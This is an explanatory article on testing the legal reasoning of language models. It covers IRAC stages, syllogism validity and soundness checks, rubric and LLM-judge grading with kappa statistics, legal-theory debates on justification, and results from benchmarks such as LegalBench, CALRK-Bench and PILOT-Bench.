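# Testing the Legal Reasoning of Language Models with IRAC Stages and Syllogism Checks

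## IRAC, the legal syllogism and what a test can measure

IRAC divides legal analysis into four stages: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Law schools teach it for answering exam questions and writing legal memoranda. The legal syllogism, which is much older, is a three-line argument that derives a legal result from a legal rule and the facts of a case. Researchers now use both to examine how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reason about law. A model that answers a legal question correctly may have found the governing rule and applied it to the facts, or it may have guessed or relied on a rule that no longer exists. Counting right answers cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers look at the stages between the question and the answer.

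### The four stages

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, explains the stages with an example. BusinessMart, a manufacturer, sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida. Amy sues it in federal court. The issue is where the company has its "principal place of business", which bears on whether a federal court may hear the case. The rule comes from a Supreme Court decision, *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, which puts the principal place of business where the company's senior officers direct and control it. To apply the rule, a lawyer picks out the relevant facts, which are that the chief executive and the board are senior officers and that they work in California. The Texas sales and the Florida factory are irrelevant under this rule. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's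 principal place of business is in California.

Most of the work in IRAC is in the application stage. Georgia State University's *The IRAC Model of Legal Reasoning*, a guide for undergraduates, compares legal analysis to proving a theorem, where the student has to show every step. A student who jumps from the issue to the answer may earn little credit even if the answer is right.

### The legal syllogism

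A syllogism has a major premise, which states something general, a minor premise, which states something about a particular case, and a conclusion. The University of Texas School of Law's *The memo* (2006) gives a version for law students: all humans will eventually die; my legal-writing professor is human; so my legal-writing professor will eventually die. In a legal syllogism the major premise is a rule of law and the minor premise is a statement of the facts. In symbols:

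- for all x, P(x) implies Q(x);
- P(a);
- therefore Q(a).

Here x stands for any case, P for the rule's conditions, Q for the legal result, and a for the case at hand. The conclusion follows from the premises whatever P, Q and a mean, so the form alone cannot establish what the law is. The federal judge Ruggero Aldisert, whom Temple Law School quotes in *The Force of Logic*, gave this example: a law that intrudes on the zone of privacy in the Bill of Rights is unconstitutional; a ban on contraceptives intrudes on it; so the ban is unconstitutional. The argument is valid, so lawyers who dispute it dispute whether its two premises are true.

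IRAC is closely related to the syllogism. Robbins (2003), in *Paradigm Lost*, an article on teaching legal argument, calls IRAC "a watered-down version of the syllogism" and complains that students learn it without knowing where it comes from. Susie Salmon, a teacher of legal writing, explains in *Arizona Attorney* (2014) that labeling the first premise "rule" and the second "facts" turns a deduction into something very like IRAC.

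The translation does not fully capture the issue or the application. The issue is the question whether Q(a) holds, so it is not a premise. The application has to argue that the facts satisfy the rule as well as report them. "The chief executive works in California" does not by itself establish P(a), because the *Hertz* rule concerns officers who direct and control the company, and somebody has to argue that a chief executive is one of them. Lawyers use the term subsumption for showing that particular facts satisfy each element of a legal rule, and German legal training has its own written format for it. Comparisons with earlier cases also belong in the application. Robbins places them in support of the minor premise and adds that an analogy by itself proves nothing. A justification in this form can be checked line by line, even though legal theorists dispute whether law is fundamentally deductive.

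### A deadline that ends on a Sunday

*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of data-protection questions for teams of cooperating language models, illustrates a legal issue with a filing deadline that falls on a Sunday. The example is worth working out in full because the governing rule is short and gives a definite answer.

On Thursday, 5 March 2026, a US federal judge orders a company to file a response within 10 days. The tenth day is Sunday, 15 March. The company files on the afternoon of Monday, 16 March, which is not a legal holiday. Is the response on time?

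Rule 6(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the count. It excludes the day of the event that starts the period and includes every day after that, even weekends and holidays. Under subparagraph (C), the last day is included, but if it is a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday, the period continues to the end of the next day that is none of these. The table shows the correct analysis beside the parts of the syllogism.

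| IRAC stage | Part of the syllogism | The Sunday deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The question whether Q(a) | Was the company's response on time? |
| Rule | For all x, P(x) implies Q(x) | If the last day of a period in days is a weekend day or legal holiday, a filing is on time when it arrives by the end of the next day that is neither. |
| Application | P(a) | Without 5 March, the tenth day is 15 March, a Sunday. The next day is a Monday and not a legal holiday. The company filed on that Monday. |
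| Conclusion | Q(a) | The response was on time. |

Even here, the premise that 15 March 2026 is a Sunday comes from the calendar, not from the rule or the court file. Jing and colleagues add "common sense" to IRAC as a fifth component to cover inferences that neither the rules nor the recorded facts supply.

The rule is also defeasible, meaning that an exception or a further fact can defeat its result. Suppose the order had read "no later than 15 March" instead of "within 10 days". According to the 2009 committee notes to Rule 6, the counting provisions apply only to periods that must be computed, not to fixed dates. The Monday filing would then be late, although the calendar and the filing date are unchanged.

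### Five faulty analyses

An analysis of the same facts can go wrong at any stage. The first faulty one misses the issue:

> The ten days ended on 15 March, and the company filed its response on 16 March. After a period has expired, a court may extend it only on a motion and only if excusable neglect caused the delay. The company made no motion, so its response is late.

Rule 6(b) does contain that provision on extensions. But the writer assumes the deadline was missed and never addresses the only question the case raises, which is what happens when the tenth day is a Sunday.

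The next analysis sees the question and answers it with the wrong rule:

> When the last day of a period is a Sunday, the period ends on the last working day before it. This period therefore ended on Friday, 13 March, so the Monday filing is late.

This rule exists, but it applies to periods counted backwards from an event. If a paper is due 21 days before a hearing and the twenty-first day is a Saturday, the party has to file by the Friday before.

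A third writer knows the rule and misreads a fact:

> The judge made the order on Tuesday, 3 March. The tenth day was Friday, 13 March, an ordinary working day, so the period ended then. The Monday filing is late.

If this writer had been off by one day instead of two, the count would have ended on Saturday, 14 March, the period would have extended to the same Monday, and the answer would have been correct.

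In the fourth analysis the premises are all true and the conclusion does not follow from them:

> The tenth day was a Sunday, so the period ran to the end of Monday, 16 March. The company filed on Monday afternoon. Its response is therefore one day late.

The last one reaches the right conclusion by a wrong rule:

> Weekends and holidays do not count in periods of less than 11 days. The tenth working day after 5 March is Thursday, 19 March. The company filed on 16 March, so its response is on time.

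That was the law until 1 December 2009, and older judgments and textbooks still contain it. The answer "on time" does not reveal the mistake. The mistake would show only if the company had filed on Tuesday, 17 March, because that filing would be timely under the old rule but late under the present one.

### Correctness, validity, soundness, coherence and faithfulness

Five terms distinguish the ways in which these analyses are flawed. A final answer is correct if it matches the one the law gives. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A whole text is coherent if the stated facts, the rule and the conclusion fit together without contradiction or missing steps. The stated reasons are faithful if they are the ones on which the answer depends.

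| Analysis | Final answer | Valid | Sound | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct analysis | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missed issue | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong rule | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misread fact | Wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Wrong | No | No | No |
| Right conclusion by a wrong rule | Right | Yes | No | Yes |

A validity check catches only one of the five faulty analyses, though a logician with no legal training could do it. A soundness check catches all five, but the grader must know the current Rule 6 and have read the order. Even a sound answer can miss the issue. For example, a response that discussed only whether the company had used the right form could be sound without addressing the Sunday.

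The difference between validity and coherence is less obvious. Suppose an analysis dates the order 5 March in its first sentence but 3 March when it counts the days. Its final inference, from a period that ended on Friday to a late filing on Monday, is valid, but the text contradicts itself. An analysis can also have the opposite defect, a missing premise. "The tenth day was a Sunday, so the Monday filing is on time" contains no falsehood or contradiction, but it omits the rule that links the two halves. Logicians call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. Lawyers use them constantly, and a grader has to decide whether the missing premise was too obvious to state or the writer did not know it.

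The table has no column for faithfulness because readers can't judge it from the text alone. A model could produce the correct analysis word for word whether its answer depended on the rule and the dates or only on a tendency to answer "on time" whenever a question mentions a Sunday and a Monday. To find out which, an experimenter has to change something and check the answer again. If the company files on Tuesday, 17 March, the answer should switch to "late". If the judge makes the order on Thursday, 1 October 2026, the tenth day is again a Sunday, but the following Monday is Columbus Day, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Holidays* lists for 12 October, so a Tuesday filing should count as on time. Faithful reasoning can still be unsound, as when a model cites the pre-2009 rule and actually relies on it.

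### Why the final answer was not enough

Many legal test questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses will be right about half the time if the answers are evenly split. The pre-2009 rule illustrates a larger problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, makes the general point that a score for outcomes alone does not distinguish a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. In law, the steps also matter because a lawyer who relies on an answer has to be able to defend it.

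*Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (Kang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that a model can get a respectable score for its answers even when its reasoning is almost never judged sound. The researchers asked ChatGPT yes-or-no questions about Malaysian contract law and an Australian statute on dependent children. They graded its final answers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. ChatGPT scored 0.67 on the Australian scenarios and 0.44 on the Malaysian ones. Law students then read its reasoning for 40 of the scenarios and agreed that it was correct and consistent in only two. The study tested a 2023 model on a small set of problems, so these figures are no guide to what current models can do.

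### Traces, rubrics and graders

The students read a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text in which a model sets out steps towards its answer. Most tests that look past the final answer use these traces. A trace shows what the model wrote, which may not be what produced the answer. Models also write traces for tasks far outside law. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, sorts the criteria that researchers apply to them into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and notes that one step can fail several of these at once. A computer can check a step in arithmetic, but a person usually has to judge a step such as "the chief executive is an officer who directs the company".

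To make those judgements less arbitrary, researchers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader scores separately. A rubric for the Sunday deadline might give one point each for identifying the Sunday issue, stating the rule in Rule 6(a)(1)(C), counting to 15 March, checking that Monday is not a holiday, and concluding that the response is on time. The analysis that relies on the pre-2009 rule would get the point for its conclusion but lose most of the others.

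Guha and colleagues use a shorter list of two criteria. They count an explanation as "correct" if it doesn't misstate a rule or a fact, reach the wrong outcome, or make an error in logic or arithmetic. They separately assess whether it contains analysis, to catch explanations that avoid errors by saying very little. Their example is a contract in which Alice sells Bob her bike. In US law, the Uniform Commercial Code covers sales of goods. An explanation that reports the sale, cites the Code's coverage of goods and concludes that the Code applies has no errors, but it earns no credit for analysis because it never mentions that a bike is a good.

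Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many studies hand the rubric to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. But the judge may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. If both models get the current Rule 6 wrong, the judge will pass the outdated analysis. Researchers therefore usually compare a sample of the judge's marks with marks from human experts, and compare the experts' marks with each other.

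Raw percentages of agreement flatter graders, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of answers on which two graders agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each mark, then

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

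Suppose two graders each pass 80 answers out of 100 and give the same mark on 84. They would be expected to agree on 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement, as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be used with more than two graders and with missing marks, and on a graded scale it can count a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point difference.

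Kang and colleagues had three annotators grade 18 of their scenarios again, and report a kappa of 0.55 over all criteria and 0.75 when questions about ChatGPT's assumptions were excluded. They attribute the difference to the subjectivity of those questions, which a law lecturer told them is also a common problem in legal education. A low kappa can therefore result from questions on which competent lawyers disagree, as well as from careless grading. A high kappa doesn't prove that the marks are right, because graders can make the same mistake. For example, two graders who both used the pre-2009 method of counting deadlines would agree that the company had until 19 March.

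## What legal theory says these structures capture

Legal theorists distinguish between internal justification, which concerns whether a decision follows from the premises the judge adopted, and external justification, which concerns whether the judge has good grounds for those premises. A grader of a legal argument could check either one. The Polish theorist Jerzy Wróblewski introduced the distinction in the early 1970s, and the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy made it part of his theory of legal argument.

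### Internal and external justification

A murder case in Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, illustrates how much can lie between a rule and the facts. The accused has killed a sleeping person. The argument for life imprisonment runs through five premises:

1. Whoever commits murder is to be punished by life imprisonment.
2. Whoever treacherously kills a human being commits murder.
3. To kill by knowingly exploiting the fact that a victim is unsuspecting and defenceless is to kill treacherously.
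4. Whoever kills a sleeping person who has taken no special precautions knowingly exploits that fact.
5. The accused killed a sleeping person who had taken no special precautions.

Premise 1 is the legal norm and premise 5 describes the case. Premises 2 to 4 are the subsumption steps, which connect the word "murder" to the words that describe what happened. In the notation of the legal syllogism, these steps lead from a description of the facts, S(a), to the rule's condition, P(a).

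A reader checks the internal justification by confirming that each step connects to the next. If premise 4 were missing, a reader with no legal training could find the gap. Someone might object to premise 4 itself, arguing that a killer who never noticed the victim was asleep did not "knowingly" exploit anything. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the statute, earlier decisions and arguments about the purpose of the rule, all of which lie outside the text. A coherence check compares the parts of a text with each other, so it can test only the internal justification. Even if the writer cites a decision in support of premise 4, the check cannot establish that the court decided what the writer claims.

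Alexy considers the objection that the deduction is an empty formality, since the real decisions are made in defending the premises. He replies that writing out the deduction shows which premises the judge needs and therefore has to defend. This is also useful in practice when a language model writes the deduction. A grader can challenge premise 4 if the trace includes it, but has to guess the missing premises if the trace goes straight from "killed a sleeping person" to "life imprisonment".

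Rodríguez (2024), in *Legal Adjudication, Material Correctness, and Moral Objectivity*, attributes some theorists' view that easy cases need only internal justification to an ambiguity in the word "justification", which can require only a valid argument (the weak sense) or a sound one (the strong sense). In the strong sense, easy cases need correct premises as much as hard ones do, because a judge needs some standard of correctness even to recognise that a case is easy. The Sunday deadline is a very easy case, yet the analysis based on the pre-2009 rule still had the wrong major premise.

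### Two valid arguments about one park

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule against vehicles in a park to show why rules need interpretation. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Suppose Dana rides an ordinary bicycle into the park, and two judges agree on the rule's wording and on what she did.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
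|---|---|---|
| Rule | A visitor owes a fine if, and only if, she brings a vehicle into the park. | The same |
| Reading of "vehicle" | Anything on wheels that carries a person | Anything on wheels that carries a person and has a motor |
| Facts | Dana rode in on a bicycle, which has wheels and no motor. | The same |
| Conclusion | Dana owes a fine. | Dana does not owe a fine. |

Both arguments are valid, though Judge B's depends on the words "only if", because "whoever brings in a vehicle owes a fine" implies nothing about a visitor who doesn't bring one. Both are also coherent, so a checker that doesn't assess the meaning of "vehicle" has to pass both. If the word has one correct meaning in this rule, at most one of the arguments is sound.

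*On the Legal Syllogism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2019) quotes a 1955 passage in which Hart called such questions "hybrid". When the judges ask whether Dana brought in a vehicle, they are asking whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle for the purpose of this rule, even though the question looks like one of fact.

Two judges who disagree about whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" under a city bylaw would have to defend their answers outside the syllogism. Spaak's *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law* summarises the order that the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick proposed for doing so. Judges begin with the text, turn to the rest of the legal system if the text is indeterminate, and consider the rule's purpose if that doesn't settle it either. Judge A might cite a dictionary that lists bicycles as vehicles. Judge B might answer that another city bylaw mentions "vehicles and bicycles",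 as if they were different things. If neither point is decisive, the judges will have to argue about whether the council wanted to prevent noise and fumes or collisions with children.

### MacCormick's defence of deduction

MacCormick summed up legal reasoning as "rule plus facts yields conclusion", though he accepted that deduction alone rarely settles a disputed case. His claim is about how judges justify decisions, not how they reach them. A judge may decide on a hunch and still write an opinion whose reasons support the decision. A syllogism check likewise evaluates a model's reasoning trace as a justification for its answer, without testing whether the trace is faithful to how the model reached that answer.

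MacCormick insists on deduction, even though it settles little, because he holds that interpretive arguments only make sense as legal arguments within the syllogism. A dispute about whether bicycles are vehicles matters in court because the rule attaches a fine to bringing a vehicle in. Lawyers therefore have to go through every concept in a statute and ask what counts as an instance of it.

He also argued that a reason in one case has to be a reason in every relevantly similar case. In the Bible, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon finds out which one is the mother by proposing to cut the baby in half. He gives her the baby because she is its mother. According to MacCormick, giving that reason commits Solomon to a general principle about mothers and children, even if the principle has exceptions. By the same reasoning, if Judge A fines Dana, the judge also has to fine roller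 skaters or explain why their case is different.

Choosing between possible general rulings requires what MacCormick called second-order justification. The ruling must not contradict other legal norms and must make sense within the legal system. If more than one ruling meets both requirements, the judge compares their consequences. MacCormick used "coherence" to mean this fit with the legal system, not just the coherence of a single text. Judge B's opinion could be free of contradictions and still not make sense alongside the city's other traffic rules.

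Spaak broadly accepts this account but notes a technical difficulty. Logicians define validity in terms of truth, and some philosophers deny that norms can be true or false. Spaak still thinks the legal syllogism must be valid, but admits that it is hard to see exactly how.

### Precedents, exceptions and purposes

Edward Levi, an American legal scholar, described a different pattern in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). A common-law court sees a similarity between the present case and an earlier one, states the rule it finds in the earlier case, and applies that rule to the present one. On this account, the rule comes from the comparison, so the court does not start from a fixed major premise.

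MacCormick replies that applying a precedent to new facts is deductive once its *ratio decidendi*, the rule on which the decision rests, has been extracted. The extraction itself is not deductive, so the comparison between cases stays outside the syllogism. If an earlier court held that a horse-drawn cart was a vehicle, for example, someone has to decide whether the wheels, the size or the horse made the difference before the argument can be checked for validity. MacCormick also concedes that premises drawn from precedents are more tentative than those drawn from statutes.

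Exceptions cause a different problem. In standard logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, but legal rules are defeasible, so their conclusions may no longer follow once an exception is added. An ambulance driver who enters the park owes a fine under the rule, but not if an ordinance exempts emergency vehicles. Alexy resolves such conflicts with a further deduction from a rule about rules, for example that a specific norm prevails over a general one. He adds that there is no conflict to resolve until each of the conflicting results has been deduced. This is a reasonable defence of the syllogism as part of legal reasoning, but it doesn't help a grader who doesn't know about the ordinance, because the argument for fining the driver is valid as written. *Two remarks on legal justification* considers a more general objection, that legal norms regulate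 only normal cases. If that is right, a judge also needs grounds for treating the case as normal.

Courts must resolve some conflicts by weighing one principle against another. Alexy's example is a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A regional court ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with freedom of expression. "Born Murderer" was one of a series of joke names, and the court found it at most a moderate injury to the officer's rights, so damages for it were disproportionate. "Cripple" was a serious injury, and damages for that were justified. Alexy argues that this kind of balancing has a rational structure of its own, but its premises are judgements of degree, which a grader would miss by asking only whether each element of a rule is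 present.

Duarte d'Almeida's objection is more radical. *R v Luffe* (1807) concerned an English statute that gave justices of the peace powers over a man if a "single woman" named him as the father of her illegitimate child and the parish was likely to have to support the child. Luffe argued that the statute did not cover his case because Mary Taylor, the woman who had named him, was married to another man. The court never claimed that Taylor was single, but it held that the statute applied because Parliament's aim was to spare parishes the cost of children born outside marriage.

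Defenders of the syllogism could say that the court read the rule as covering any woman, or that it counted Taylor as single for the purpose of the rule. Either premise would make the argument valid. Duarte d'Almeida answers that the opinion contains neither, and that the court had to decide only whether the provision applied to this case, not define every case to which it applies. The decision was not an isolated one. In *Smith v Hughes* (1960), an English court held that a woman had solicited "in a street" although she was on a balcony above it. Duarte d'Almeida's alternative is still deductive, but it replaces the statement of the rule with the premise that the provision applies to the case.

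Graders face a version of this dispute. If they may freely supply missing premises, they can turn almost any opinion into a valid syllogism, but if they may not, they would have to fail the opinion in *Luffe*. In *Rationality and the Correctness of a Decision of the Application of Law*, Wróblewski himself agreed with an earlier writer that the legal syllogism is an extreme simplification.

### Judges with different philosophies

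Two judges like those in the park may disagree because one gives more weight to text and the other to purpose. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduces LePhilBench, a benchmark built around such differences. Its test set has 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with a majority opinion and a dissent that give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Three law-trained annotators labelled all 220 opinions on fourteen dimensions, such as text against purpose and strict rules against practical consequences. Pairs of annotators agreed on 69% of the labels, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.47.

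Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, then labelled the same opinions and agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On the five dimensions with the most human agreement, pairs of annotators matched 76% to 81% of the time, and models matched annotators 75% to 79% of the time. This is good evidence that the models can recognise a legal philosophy in an opinion, which is easier than reasoning with one.

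The other task comes closer to reasoning. A model predicts how an unnamed justice answered a legal question, given the facts, the question and a numerical profile of the justice based on earlier opinions. Without the profile, accuracy is 50% by design, because the input is the same for the majority and the dissent. With the profile, accuracy averaged 62% and ranged from 52% to 71%.

The profile clearly affected the answers, but models given one correctly predicted 83% of the majority answers and only 41% of the dissenting ones. Without a profile, they sided with the majority 91% of the time, which suggests that they remembered how the cases came out. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that prior knowledge of decisions may have contributed. Political leaning is another possible explanation, though the models still gained 10 percentage points when the researchers removed the conservative-liberal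 dimension from the profiles. The task also scores only the yes-or-no answer, not the reading of the law behind it.

### Rules that change and provisions that are missing

A syllogism also assumes that the rule in its first premise was in force at the relevant time. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a test of context-aware reasoning in Korean law, criticises IRAC-based benchmarks for assuming a fixed governing rule. It draws on Hart's distinction between rules that govern conduct and rules that determine which rules are valid and how they change.

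One set of 100 questions concerns timing. In one example, a court convicts a doctor of performing an abortion, and a constitutional ruling later retroactively invalidates the criminal provisions. The model has to choose the dates of the act and the judgment that would allow a court to reach a similar conclusion. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5, a model from August 2025, answered 5% of questions correctly when the old rule governed and 60% when the new one did. At its highest setting, it answered 49% and 77% correctly. This pattern would result if the model applied current law to events governed by an earlier rule, the reverse of the mistake in the pre-2009 analysis of the Sunday deadline. The weakness was less severe in Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 72% and 82% at a low reasoning setting.

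Another 279 questions ask whether the model has been given enough law. In one, a retired worker whose former employer is bankrupt wants to know whether retirement pay can be claimed outside the bankruptcy procedure. The model is given an article under which "estate claims" are payable at any time, but not the article that defines them, which is one of the options it can request. A model could assume that retirement pay qualifies and write a valid syllogism. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time when it had every necessary provision and 65% of the time when it had only some of them. At the minimal setting it scored 72% on the incomplete sets, so more reasoning made it worse. Jung and colleagues suspect that models supply the missing law from memory. The questions come from only 22 legal consultations, so they are a narrower sample than their number suggests.

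The remaining 100 questions ask why courts changed their conclusion on an issue, such as whether forced sex within a marriage is rape. The options are a change in social norms, the text of the law, precedent or factual conditions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% and GPT-5 55% at the low setting. Some of the wrong answers may be less serious than a wrong date or a missing provision, because a change in social norms can lead a court to overturn a precedent.

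## Tests that give each stage its own task

The most direct way to build a test from IRAC is to write questions for each stage and score each stage separately. LegalBench is the main example. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) started it as a prototype of 44 tasks. They kept each task small enough for a lawyer to write in a few hours and invited other lawyers to contribute. The full release a year later had 162 tasks from 36 sources.

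### Six types of legal reasoning

The prototype had tasks for the IRAC stages and a "classification" group for legal work that does not follow IRAC, such as identifying the type of a contract clause. In the 2023 release, Guha and colleagues divided this other work into two types. Interpretation tasks require a model to classify a legal text or extract information from it. Rhetorical-understanding tasks require a model to recognise the function of a piece of legal argument, for example whether a sentence in a judgment defines a term.

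The six task types are issue-spotting, rule-recall, rule-application, rule-conclusion, interpretation and rhetorical, and they differ greatly in size. Interpretation has 118 tasks and rhetorical has 10. Only 34 tasks belong to IRAC, with 17 for issues, 5 for rules, and 12 that serve for both application and conclusion. An average that counts every task equally therefore mostly measures how well a model reads contracts, privacy policies and similar documents.

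The table gives one item for each IRAC stage. The last two rows concern diversity jurisdiction, under which a US federal court can hear a claim if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

| Stage | What the model receives | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A forum post by someone on social support whose caseworkers want a year of bank records, with the question whether the post concerns public benefits | Yes |
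| Rule | A request for the four requirements for certifying a class action in federal court | Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy |
| Application | The diversity rule, an instruction to explain, and these facts: Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000 over legal malpractice | An explanation that the parties come from different states but the claim is too small |
| Conclusion | The same rule and facts, without the instruction to explain | No jurisdiction |

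Issue-spotting is a coarser skill here than in a law exam. In 16 of the 17 issue tasks, the model reads a post from a Reddit forum for legal advice and decides whether it involves a particular area of law. For the Sunday deadline, a model could pass such a task by recognising a question of civil procedure, even if it overlooked the question about the Sunday.

The conclusion tasks are narrow in a different way, because the prompt supplies the rule. A model that remembered only the pre-2009 method of counting days could still get full marks on a conclusion task about deadlines. The tasks are designed this way so that a wrong answer points to a problem with using the rule rather than remembering it.

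### Grading the application stage

Conclusion tasks are graded only on the outcome. For application tasks, Guha and colleagues asked the model to explain its answer, and a person with legal training marked each explanation separately for correctness and analysis, the two criteria from the bike-sale example. The grader used a guide that listed the inferences each explanation needed and the usual mistakes.

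Sophia's lawsuit shows why the explanation needs its own mark. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that there was no jurisdiction because the claim was too small, but it also wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which gets the meaning of "diverse" backwards. Its explanation therefore fails for correctness even though its conclusion passes. In another case, Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, stated that a bike-shop owner was domiciled in Louisiana, although the facts established only that the shop was there.

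An explanation failed on analysis if it gave only an outcome, or repeated the rule and the facts without connecting them. Both failures correspond to a missing subsumption step, which would apply the rule to the facts.

These are the average scores from 2023, in per cent:

| Model | Issue | Rule | Application: correctness | Application: analysis | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 59.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 89.9 |
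| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 58.5 | 44.2 | 78.0 |
| Claude-1 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 59.0 | 79.5 |

All three models scored lower on the correctness of their explanations than on their conclusions, by about 8 points for GPT-4 and 18 to 20 points for the other two. Guha and colleagues had found the same pattern with the older models in the prototype. Part of the gap comes from the grading, because an explanation with the wrong outcome counts as incorrect, and one with the right outcome can still contain other errors.

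The columns use different scales, so the first row doesn't show that GPT-4 is strong on issues and weak on rules. The issue tasks are mostly yes-or-no questions, which Guha and colleagues scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Incite-7B-Base, a small open model, did that on nine of the issue tasks and averaged 50.1%, so GPT-3.5's 60.9% is a poor score. The rule tasks include open questions, on which guessing scores close to zero. The averages also hide large differences within a stage. GPT-4 scored 70.6% at spotting issues in tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, and above 95% for immigration, traffic and estates.

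### Does LegalBench still separate strong models?

Current models score much higher than most of those from 2023, but they are hard to tell apart. Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, ranked 151 models on its LegalBench leaderboard of 13 October 2026. Claude Fable 5 is first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The tenth model scored 86.97%. GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 86.02%, so the best score has risen by about two and a half points in more than a year.

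Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the leading LegalBench score an error margin of 0.33 points. Only 0.26 points separate first place from third, so the order of the top three means very little. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models from each other, and Vals AI describes LegalBench's overall score as "largely saturated". LegalBench can still separate strong models from weak ones, as GPT-3.5's score of 64.37% on the same leaderboard shows.

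The LegalBench ranking also differs from other measures of ability. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on Vals AI's general index in June 2026 but is 53rd on LegalBench, behind the older Opus 4.6.

The scores by task type are somewhat more informative. According to Vals AI, the best models score about 92% on issue-spotting and on conclusions, while the top score for rhetorical analysis is 84%. GPT-4 already scored 89.9% on conclusions in 2023, so the conclusion tasks left little room for improvement from the start.

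Models may lose some points because the questions are ambiguous. Vals AI gives the example of a question about where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit, and a model that answered Rule 5 got no credit. Vals AI acknowledges that both rules deal with notice and that the question only implies which kind is intended. A lawyer might well ask for clarification. If many of the remaining errors are like this, a higher score would reflect better guesses about what the question-writer meant.

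### Three stages of a patent appeal

LegalBench's tasks for different stages use different facts, but *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests three stages on the same 15,482 cases. The cases are appeals to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which applicants can file when a US patent examiner rejects their application. The models read the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings, and predict labels taken from the board's records.

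The table shows the best scores among nine models from 2025 or earlier in the paper's basic setting, which gives the models the two sides' arguments as separate passages. An exact score is the share of appeals for which a model gives precisely the right label or set of labels. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Stage | What the model predicts | Best exact score | Best macro-F1 |
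|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which sections of patent law are in dispute (five labels) | 59.6% (o3) | 0.66 |
| Rule | Which procedural regulations the board cites (nine labels) | 63.1% (GPT-4o) | 0.27 |
| Conclusion | The outcome of the appeal (six broad labels) | 58.6% (o3) | 0.24 |

The low macro-F1 scores in the last two rows show that the models rarely recognise uncommon rules and outcomes. The exact scores for outcomes may also overstate the models' ability. Solar Pro 2, a commercial model, got 53.9% of outcomes right with a macro-F1 of 0.14. If the most common outcome made up slightly more than half the cases, a model that always gave that outcome would get similar scores. In that case, o3's 58.6% would be only about five points better than always giving that outcome.

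*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) recommends that benchmarks built from court records report this constant-answer baseline and check whether the input contains the answer. To keep the answer out of the input, Jang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the sentences of each decision by role, and removed the board's own opinion. However, no person checked the sorting, and the remaining arguments still come from the board's account of the case, which it wrote after deciding. An examiner's finding may also name the section a rejection is based on, in which case the issue task partly measures whether a model can find the section number in the text.

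On issues, the best open model, Qwen-8B, has a micro-F1 score of 0.77, about the same as Solar Pro 2's. Micro-F1 is calculated after pooling all the labels. The paper's abstract wrongly compares Qwen's exact score, about 0.56, with the commercial models' micro-F1 scores, which are above 0.75. The large gap on this task is between Qwen and the other small open models.

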